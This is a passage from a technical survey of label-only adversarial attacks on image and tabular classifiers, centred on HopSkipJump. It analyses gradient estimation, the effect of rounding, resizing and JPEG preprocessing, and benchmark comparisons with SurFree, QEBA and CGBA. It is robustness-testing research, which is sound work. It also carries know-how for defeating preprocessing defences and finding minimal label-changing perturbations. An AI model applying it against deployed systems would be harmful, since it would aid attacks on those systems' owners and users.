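| Breast cancer (tabular) | 0.280 | 0.283 | 0.370 |
| Diabetes (tabular) | 0.073 | 0.077 | 0.123 |
| ijcnn (tabular) | 0.043 | 0.044 | 0.052 |
| Fashion-MNIST (images) | 0.049 | 0.073 | 0.581 |
| MNIST (images) | 0.043 | 0.072 | 1.45 |

On the small tabular datasets, HopSkipJump overestimated the smallest distance by 20% to 70%. On MNIST, it made the model look 34 times as robust as it was. More queries would probably not have eliminated this error, because the batches had already grown from 100 to 632 queries per round.

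Zhang and colleagues blame the rugged boundary. In their two-dimensional example, a label-only search is stuck at one corner of the boundary although another corner is closer to the original input, because every path to it along the boundary first leads away from that input. The size of the input may matter too. On MNIST, Cube, a method that uses scores and changes only a few values at a time, reached a distance of 0.31, almost five times closer than HopSkipJump. This fits the geometry of trees, where changing a value adds distance but can't affect the output unless the value crosses a threshold. But Cube's access to scores also helped.

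Model-specific tools are the better choice for someone testing their own trees. LT-Attack took about a quarter of a second per MNIST digit, and the exact solver took about half a minute. *Symmetry Defense Against XGBoost Adversarial Perturbation Attacks* (2023) lists HopSkipJump among the methods that work on boosted trees, but reports that LT-Attack finds smaller perturbations than label-only methods.

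### Rounded inputs

Rounding the inputs gives any classifier, even a smooth neural network, a decision boundary made of faces parallel to the axes in the space of unrounded inputs. Image files usually store each value as one of 256 levels, which are 1/255, or about 0.004, apart on a scale from 0 to 1. If a system rounds its inputs to these levels, all inputs that round to the same image get the same label.

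HopSkipJump's perturbations are far smaller than one 8-bit level. For a 224 by 224 colour image at a distance of D = 10 from the original, the rule δ = D/d gives a radius of 6.6 × 10^(−5). The typical change to a single value is 1.7 × 10^(−7), about 1/23,000 of a level. If the centre is an 8-bit image, rounding erases every perturbation, so the classifier receives the same image and returns the same label each time.

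If the centre is not rounded, the perturbations can still change the few values near a rounding threshold. About 40 of the 150,528 values lie within three spreads of a threshold. If all the components of the network's normal have similar sizes, the components for these 40 values account for 1.6% of its length, so the cosine between the estimate and the normal cannot exceed about 0.016, however many queries the tester makes.

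Ordinary computer arithmetic causes the same problem at short distances because its precision is limited. Neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers between 0.5 and 1 are 6 × 10^(−8) apart. At D = 1, the typical perturbation is only 1.7 × 10^(−8), so more than 90% of perturbations to values in that range are rounded away. Runs do get this close, with Chen and colleagues reporting a median distance of 0.84 on ImageNet after 20,000 queries. The tenfold larger radius in their appendix would avoid most of the loss.

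Sitawarin, Tramèr and Carlini (2022), in *Preprocessors Matter! Realistic Decision-Based Attacks on Machine Learning Systems*, measured the effect of rounding on 1,000 ImageNet images, with a ResNet-18 and 5,000 queries per image. Without rounding, HopSkipJump reached a mean distance of 3.6. With rounding to 8 bits, it reached 29.1 at its default settings and 5.0 after they tuned a parameter γ. They call γ the update step size, but in Foolbox, the software package whose HopSkipJump implementation they used, γ multiplies both the search tolerance and the sampling radius. Their results for rounding to 4 bits, which leaves 16 levels, show how the distance depends on γ. The middle column gives the typical perturbation of one value when the centre is at distance 10 from the original.

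| γ | Perturbation per value, in 4-bit levels | Mean distance found |
|---|---|---|
| 10 (default) | 0.00003 | 32.3 |
| 100 | 0.0003 | 29.8 |
| 1,000 | 0.003 | 22.7 |
| 10,000 | 0.03 | 11.2 |
| 100,000 | 0.3 | 9.7 |

HopSkipJump worked best when the perturbations were a sizeable fraction of a level. For an 8-bit image of this size, changing each value by about one level takes a radius of √d/255, or 1.5. By the earlier formula for k, most of the signal survives curvature at that radius only if the boundary is, on average, at least as flat as a sphere of radius 300. A tester who needs a smaller radius can change a random 1% of the values by one level each, which gives a radius of 0.15. This works if the normal does not depend mainly on a few values.

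In the robustness benchmark *RoBIC*, Maho, Bonnet and colleagues (2021) call it a mistake to ignore rounding, because a label-changing image must be one that a file can store. They found that label-only methods gave better results when they rounded in every iteration instead of once at the end. This is probably because rounding an image to 8 bits shifts it by about 0.001 along the boundary's normal, randomly toward either side. An image almost exactly on the boundary then returns to its original class about half the time.

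### Cropping, resizing and compression

Most image systems also crop or resize a picture before classifying it, so many different inputs reach the network as the same image. Sitawarin and colleagues note that a search wastes queries on changes the network never receives. HopSkipJump's mean distance was 4.2 when the system cropped 256 by 256 images to 224 by 224, compared with 3.6 for the network alone. The distance rose to 16.5 when the system shrank 1,024 by 1,024 images to the same size by keeping about one pixel in 21.

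These increases are close to the ratios of the image widths, 1.14 and 4.6, as expected if the search spreads its changes evenly over all the pixels, including those that the system discards. The normal has no component along a discarded pixel, so it lies entirely in the subspace of retained pixels (ρ = 1). Sampling only in that subspace therefore reduces the noise without losing any signal. For small batches and the larger images, this makes the cosine about 4.6 times as high. When Sitawarin and colleagues ran the search at the network's own input size and then transferred the changes to the full image, the mean distances returned to 3.6 for cropping and 3.7 for resizing.

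For steps such as rounding and JPEG compression, which have no such subspace, they averaged the differences that remained after preprocessing instead of the perturbations they had drawn, then used a smooth approximation of the preprocessing step to convert the resulting direction back to the original image. The mean distance fell from 9.7 to 3.1 for 4-bit rounding and from 9.2 to 1.5 for JPEG at quality 60. Both new distances are below the 3.6 for the network alone. A tester who ignored the compression would have concluded that it made the system more than twice as robust, even though the better search found label-changing inputs closer than those for the network alone.

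More queries do not make up for ignoring the preprocessing. With *QEBA*'s sampling and up to 50,000 queries per image, the distances levelled off after about 10,000 queries, and a search that ignored the preprocessing never matched one that allowed for it. Gao, Shumailov and Fawaz (2022), in *Rethinking Image-Scaling Attacks*, also designed their sampling around the resizing step, and found that most defences meant to protect that step were ineffective against their attack. Preprocessing also matters when the attack makes no queries to the tested model. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness against Preprocessing used in Blackbox Face Recognition* (2025) reports that allowing for it made images crafted on one face recognition system more effective against others.

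Filters can also seem to protect a model because a label-only search run without the filter stops just past the boundary, where a small change to the image can restore its original label. *From Attack to Defense* (2024) reports that reducing the number of levels, median smoothing or JPEG filtering returned most label-changing images to their original class, even at mild settings. To measure the robustness of the filtered system, a tester has to send every query through both the filter and the classifier.

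## What the estimate achieves in a full robustness test

A robustness test needs the distance from the original input x\* to the nearest input with a different label. HopSkipJump searches for that input by repeatedly estimating the normal as it moves along the boundary.

### The loop

For an ordinary test, HopSkipJump blends x\* with random noise and raises the share of noise until the label changes. To reach a particular label, it starts from an image that already has that label. In round t it then

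1. searches by halving along the line from the current point to x\*, which gives a boundary point at distance D from x\*,
2. estimates the normal there with 100√t queries, and
3. moves a distance D/√t along the estimate, halving this length until the new point has a changed label.

A final search gives the distance that the tester reports.

In the apple example, the unripe apple is at (0, 0) and the boundary point (1, 0.5) is 1.118 away from it. The four labelled perturbations gave the direction (0.45, 0.89). In round 1 the step is as long as that distance, so it ends at (1.5, 1.5), which is ripe. The search back towards (0, 0) stops at (0.71, 0.71), which is 1.010 from the unripe apple, while the nearest ripe apple is at distance 1.

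### What the convergence theorem covers

The alignment A is the cosine of the angle between the normal at the current boundary point and the line from x\* to that point. A is 1 at the closest boundary point, but also at any other stationary point, such as a local minimum further away.

Theorem 1 of Chen and colleagues concerns a step of length D · t^(−q), with q strictly between ½ and 1. For a classifier with two classes and a smooth S whose gradient stays away from zero on the boundary, it states that

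1 − A ≤ constant · t^(q−1)

so the search converges to a stationary point. The proof uses the true gradient, and noise from a finite batch does not appear in it. The theorem therefore gives no information about how many queries a search needs. On a flat boundary, a single step along the true gradient, followed by the search back towards x\*, ends as near to the closest point as the tester likes if the step is long enough. The cost of a label-only search there therefore comes from the noise.

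HopSkipJump's step, D/√t, corresponds to q = ½, which the theorem excludes. The proof needs the sum of the squared step fractions t^(−2q) to be finite, and at q = ½ the sum diverges, though only as fast as log t. A slightly weaker version of the argument still works, with the best alignment so far approaching 1 at a rate of about log t/√t.

Even for larger q, the proof only supports a claim about the best alignment so far. Its last step relies on the terms of a convergent series being much smaller than 1/t, which is true if they decrease monotonically but not in general.

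### A whole run as one long estimate

The sample-size law can fill part of the gap that the theorem leaves. Suppose the boundary is flat and lies at distance r from x\*, so that the current boundary point is at distance r/A. The tester then steps along an estimate whose cosine with the normal is C. In many dimensions, the estimate's sideways error is almost perpendicular to the existing sideways displacement. For small C and the best step length, the new alignment satisfies

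new A² ≈ A² + C²(1 − A²)²

For small batches, C² is about 0.64 B/d, so each round's gain is proportional to the number of queries in it. Adding up the gains over a run with N estimate queries in total gives

A² ≈ 1 / (1 + d/(0.64 N)), and a distance of r · √(1 + d/(0.64 N))

The sample-size law also applies to a full run, with the total number of queries in place of the batch size. Each step adds the newest estimate to a direction that already combines the earlier ones, so the run behaves like one long average. On a flat boundary, 5,000 queries bring the search within 12% of the smallest distance for a 28 by 28 greyscale image. For a 224 by 224 colour image, 20,000 queries leave it at 3.6 times the smallest distance.

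The same calculation gives the best step length, which is √(B/N) times the current distance D while N, the number of queries in earlier rounds, is well below d. With batches of B = 100√t queries, the best step is about 1.22 D/√t. HopSkipJump's step of D/√t achieves about 97% of the possible gain.

Chen and colleagues compared step rules on CIFAR-10, and D/√t did best. Steps of D/t and of D, which has no decay, were slightly slower, and steps of constant length did worse. The flat-boundary calculation explains this order, since D/t gives each new estimate too little weight in the running average and D gives it too much. Trying many step lengths in each round used more queries at first but later converged at a similar rate.

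### The 2019 results

In their main comparison on large images, Chen and colleagues ran three label-only methods against a ResNet-50 on 100 correctly classified ImageNet photographs from ten classes. Boundary Attack is the random walk of Brendel and colleagues. Opt Attack, from Cheng and colleagues, estimates how the distance to the boundary changes with direction. The table gives the median Euclidean distance when any wrong label counts as success.

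| Method | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack | 36.86 | 31.95 | 2.71 |
| Opt Attack | 33.60 | 13.91 | 5.26 |
| HopSkipJump | 9.75 | 2.30 | 0.84 |

On an image of this size, a distance of 0.84 means each value typically changes by about half an 8-bit level. An 8-bit image file cannot store such a change, so the last row applies to a classifier that accepts unrounded inputs.

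HopSkipJump's lead was smaller on small images, where Boundary Attack's random walk nearly matched it given enough queries. On MNIST, the medians at 1,000 queries were 6.14 for Boundary Attack and 2.46 for HopSkipJump, but at 20,000 they were 1.50 and 1.48. Making the classifier output a chosen label was much harder. On ImageNet, HopSkipJump's median for this task was still 10.95 after 20,000 queries, compared with 40.92 for Boundary Attack.

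We can also use the distances to test the flat-boundary formula. The next table compares the drop in HopSkipJump's median distance with the drop the formula predicts.

| Dataset | 1,000 to 20,000 queries, measured | 1,000 to 20,000 queries, flat boundary | 5,000 to 20,000 queries, measured | 5,000 to 20,000 queries, flat boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.7 times | 1.4 times | 1.1 times | 1.1 times |
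| CIFAR-10 (ResNet) | 4.3 times | 2.2 times | 1.6 times | 1.3 times |
| ImageNet | 11.6 times | 4.3 times | 2.7 times | 1.9 times |

The formula is close on MNIST and too pessimistic on the larger images, mostly early in the run. This is likely because the search starts at a noisy image far from x\*, on a part of the boundary that does not face x\*, and reaches closer parts as it moves. The formula covers only the final phase, when the search is on the part facing x\*.

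### How much of the result is due to the estimator

These comparisons do not isolate the effect of the estimator. HopSkipJump differs from the random walk in its step rule and boundary search as well as in how it uses labels, and Opt Attack runs a search for every direction it measures. The comparison with methods that have full access to the model is also uneven. On CIFAR-10, Chen and colleagues compare the attacks on the same task, reaching a chosen label. The Carlini–Wagner attack, a gradient-based optimisation method, needed an average distance of 0.33, and HopSkipJump reached a similar distance with 5,000 to 10,000 queries. On ImageNet, they compare the 0.96 that the Carlini–Wagner attack needed for a chosen label with HopSkipJump's result for any wrong label, which is an easier task.

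A cleaner test keeps the attack loop and replaces only the gradient estimate. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues did this by giving one version of PopSkipJump the true gradient in every round. On 100 MNIST and 50 CIFAR-10 images, they describe ordinary PopSkipJump as on par with this version and with two other methods that had full access to the model. So on images this small, noise in the estimate makes little difference once the attack has thousands of queries. Consistent with this, the flat-boundary formula predicts an excess distance of 5% for MNIST and 18% for CIFAR-10 after 12,000 queries. For a 224 by 224 colour image, it predicts a distance still 4.5 times the minimum, so the same experiment on ImageNet would be much more informative.

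Error also comes from sources other than noise in the estimate. In the MNIST test with exact labels described earlier, the random walk used about twice as many queries as HopSkipJump and ended about a quarter closer. That gap is too large to come from estimation noise on a flat boundary. HopSkipJump may have settled in worse local minima.

### A check on defences

Because the estimate uses only labels, it can expose defences that merely hide the gradient. Chen and colleagues tested this by running HopSkipJump on MNIST against defensive distillation. This defence trains a second network on the output probabilities of the first, and the second network's gradients are useless to some white-box methods. When no pixel could change by more than 0.3, HopSkipJump changed the label of 86% of images with 1,000 queries and 99% with 50,000. Within a Euclidean distance of 3, it succeeded on 91% with 2,000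 queries. With 10,000 to 50,000 queries, it matched the Carlini–Wagner attack. Masking the gradients had little effect on how many queries it needed.

They also tested a network trained on adversarial examples, a defence that does move the boundary. With 50,000 queries and the same limit of 0.3, HopSkipJump succeeded on 11.0% of images, compared with 7.4% for the basic iterative method, which takes repeated small steps along the true gradient. HopSkipJump reduced the network's accuracy on perturbed images to 87.6%, while the basic iterative method alone would have left it at about 91%.

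According to Carlini and colleagues, a label-only method that beats a gradient method is usually a sign of masked gradients. Here the gradient method may simply have been too weak, since Chen and colleagues report that the 87.6% is close to what the best white-box attacks achieved on this model. Either way, the label-only run showed that the first figure was too high. The random walk would have been little help, because it did not work for limiting the largest change to any single pixel.

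### Is the estimate worth its queries?

HopSkipJump uses most of its queries in batches during which the distance does not improve. Maho and colleagues plot distance against queries and point to long plateaus in the curves of HopSkipJump, *QEBA* and the related method GeoDA. They observe that smaller batches in HopSkipJump give less accurate directions but more frequent steps, with no loss of speed. Their method, SurFree, goes further and uses no queries to estimate the normal.

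Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also found that batch size hardly mattered when they made the batches up to five times larger in the experiment described earlier. The flat-boundary formula predicts both observations, because it depends on the total N and not on how a tester divides it into rounds. Very small batches do waste queries, since every round also needs a boundary search, so these results don't justify using no queries on estimates.

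SurFree picks a random direction perpendicular to the line from x\* to the current boundary point, and searches only the plane that contains both. If the boundary is flat, the closest boundary point in that plane lies on the circle whose diameter is this line, because the shortest line from x\* meets the boundary at a right angle. SurFree queries up to six points on the circle, initially at 10, 20 and 30 degrees to either side of the line. If the label changes at one of them, it refines the angle by binary search. Otherwise it reduces the angles slightly and tries another direction.

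On a flat boundary, each random direction SurFree tries raises A² by (1 − A²)/d on average, while spending q queries on a gradient estimate raises it by 0.64 q (1 − A²)²/d. Early in a run, when A is small, SurFree would have to use fewer than 1.6 queries per direction to match the estimate, and it uses several. With ten queries per direction, SurFree would gain more per query than the estimate only once the search is within about 9% of the smallest distance.

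The experiments gave the opposite result. Maho and colleagues ran four methods from the same starting points against a ResNet-18 on 350 ImageNet images. The table gives the share of images for which each method found a label-changing input within a Euclidean distance of 10.

| Queries | HopSkipJump | GeoDA | *QEBA* | SurFree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 13% | 25% | 32% | 44% |
| 1,000 | 23% | 52% | 46% | 57% |
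| 2,000 | 40% | 70% | 69% | 73% |

SurFree's lead shrank as the number of queries grew, and *QEBA* overtook it at around 3,750. At 10,000 queries, the mean distances were 2.09 for *QEBA*, 2.72 for SurFree, 3.48 for HopSkipJump with initial batches of 10, and 4.63 for GeoDA. HopSkipJump ran fastest because it sends queries in batches, which a computer can process in parallel. It took 4.1 seconds per image for 1,000 queries, against 7.8 for SurFree.

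Part of SurFree's lead comes from the directions it draws. HopSkipJump perturbed all pixels, while the other three methods used low-frequency patterns, and SurFree also scaled its patterns to the content of the image. When Maho and colleagues ran SurFree on raw pixels, its mean distance at 1,000 queries was 17.2 instead of 10.2. But on MNIST, where SurFree also worked on raw pixels, it still led up to about 5,000 queries. The rest of the lead probably comes from the shape of the boundary. Early in a run the moves are long, so the local normal is a poor guide to where the boundary lies at the far end of a move, whereas SurFree tests distant points directly.

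Distances from different papers are hard to combine. Mahmood and colleagues (2021) argue in *Back in Black*, a survey of 20 black-box methods, that success rates can be compared fairly only between papers that share a threat model, meaning the same access and the same limits on the attacker. A shared threat model is not enough to make distances comparable. Chen and colleagues found half of their ImageNet images within a distance of 9.75 after 1,000 queries of HopSkipJump, while in the SurFree experiment fewer than a quarter were within 10. The two experiments used different networks, images and starting points.

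### Keeping the estimate and changing the path

GeoDA also uses the estimated normal, but it starts again from x\* in every round and moves along the newest estimate until the label changes. On a flat boundary this discards what the earlier batches contributed, so GeoDA enlarges its batches quickly. At the settings in the SurFree experiment, each batch was about 1.4 times as large as the one before, so the last batch used only about 30% of all estimate queries. This may be one reason GeoDA came last at 10,000 queries. Another may be that it sampled only 5,625 low-frequency patterns.

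CGBA, the source of the search path in the latent-space method described earlier, moves along the same circle as SurFree but uses the estimated normal to choose the plane. Every point on the circle is closer to x\* than the current one, so the distance cannot increase. On a flat boundary, searching along the circle finds the best step automatically, but HopSkipJump's rule is already close to the best there, so CGBA's advantage should appear on curved boundaries.

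Like SurFree, Triangle Attack does not use the estimate. It builds triangles from the original image and two successive label-changing images. Sign-OPT, a successor of Opt Attack, estimates only whether the distance to the boundary increases or decreases when the direction changes slightly. This takes a single query, which tests a point in the new direction at the old distance. That point is a perturbed copy of the current boundary point, so Sign-OPT's average of signed directions is closely related to the Monte Carlo estimate.

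*Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* has the most recent comparison. The method it proposes still estimates a normal by Monte Carlo sampling, with batches that grow as √t. The table gives the average structural similarity between perturbed and original ImageNet images (1 means identical), and any wrong label counts as success.

| Network | Queries | Sign-OPT | HopSkipJump | CGBA |
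|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 1,000 | 0.46 | 0.55 | 0.68 |
| ResNet-50 | 10,000 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| DenseNet-121 | 1,000 | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| DenseNet-121 | 10,000 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.91 |
| Vision transformer | 1,000 | 0.43 | 0.56 | 0.83 |
| Vision transformer | 10,000 | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.99 |

CGBA led at 1,000 queries on all three networks. By 10,000 queries it had fallen behind on the two convolutional networks but not on the transformer, so no path was best on every network at both query counts.

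Structural similarity is also an unreliable substitute for distance. In targeted attacks on the ResNet-50, CGBA's similarity score fell from 0.37 at 1,000 queries to 0.33 at 10,000, even though its path cannot increase the distance. A robustness test that reports distances should therefore compare attacks by distance.

### What independent comparisons found

Most of these numbers come from papers that propose one of the competing methods. *BlackboxBench*, an exception, runs many label-only methods in one code base on 1,000 ImageNet images, one from each class, and repeated draws of such a set gave stable results. It ranks methods by success rate and number of queries. CISA, which estimates gradients with the help of a substitute model, was the best in all four settings. This supports combining estimation with outside knowledge, but not estimating from labels alone. RayS, which searches without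 estimating gradients, was the best of the random-search methods.

Suya and colleagues reviewed 164 black-box attacks and found that whether estimating gradients is the better approach depends on the goal. On neural networks, methods that estimate gradients do better at finding the smallest perturbation, which a tester needs to measure the distance to the boundary. Methods without estimates tend to do better when the tester fixes the allowed size in advance to measure accuracy within that limit, especially if the limit applies to the largest change in any single input value.
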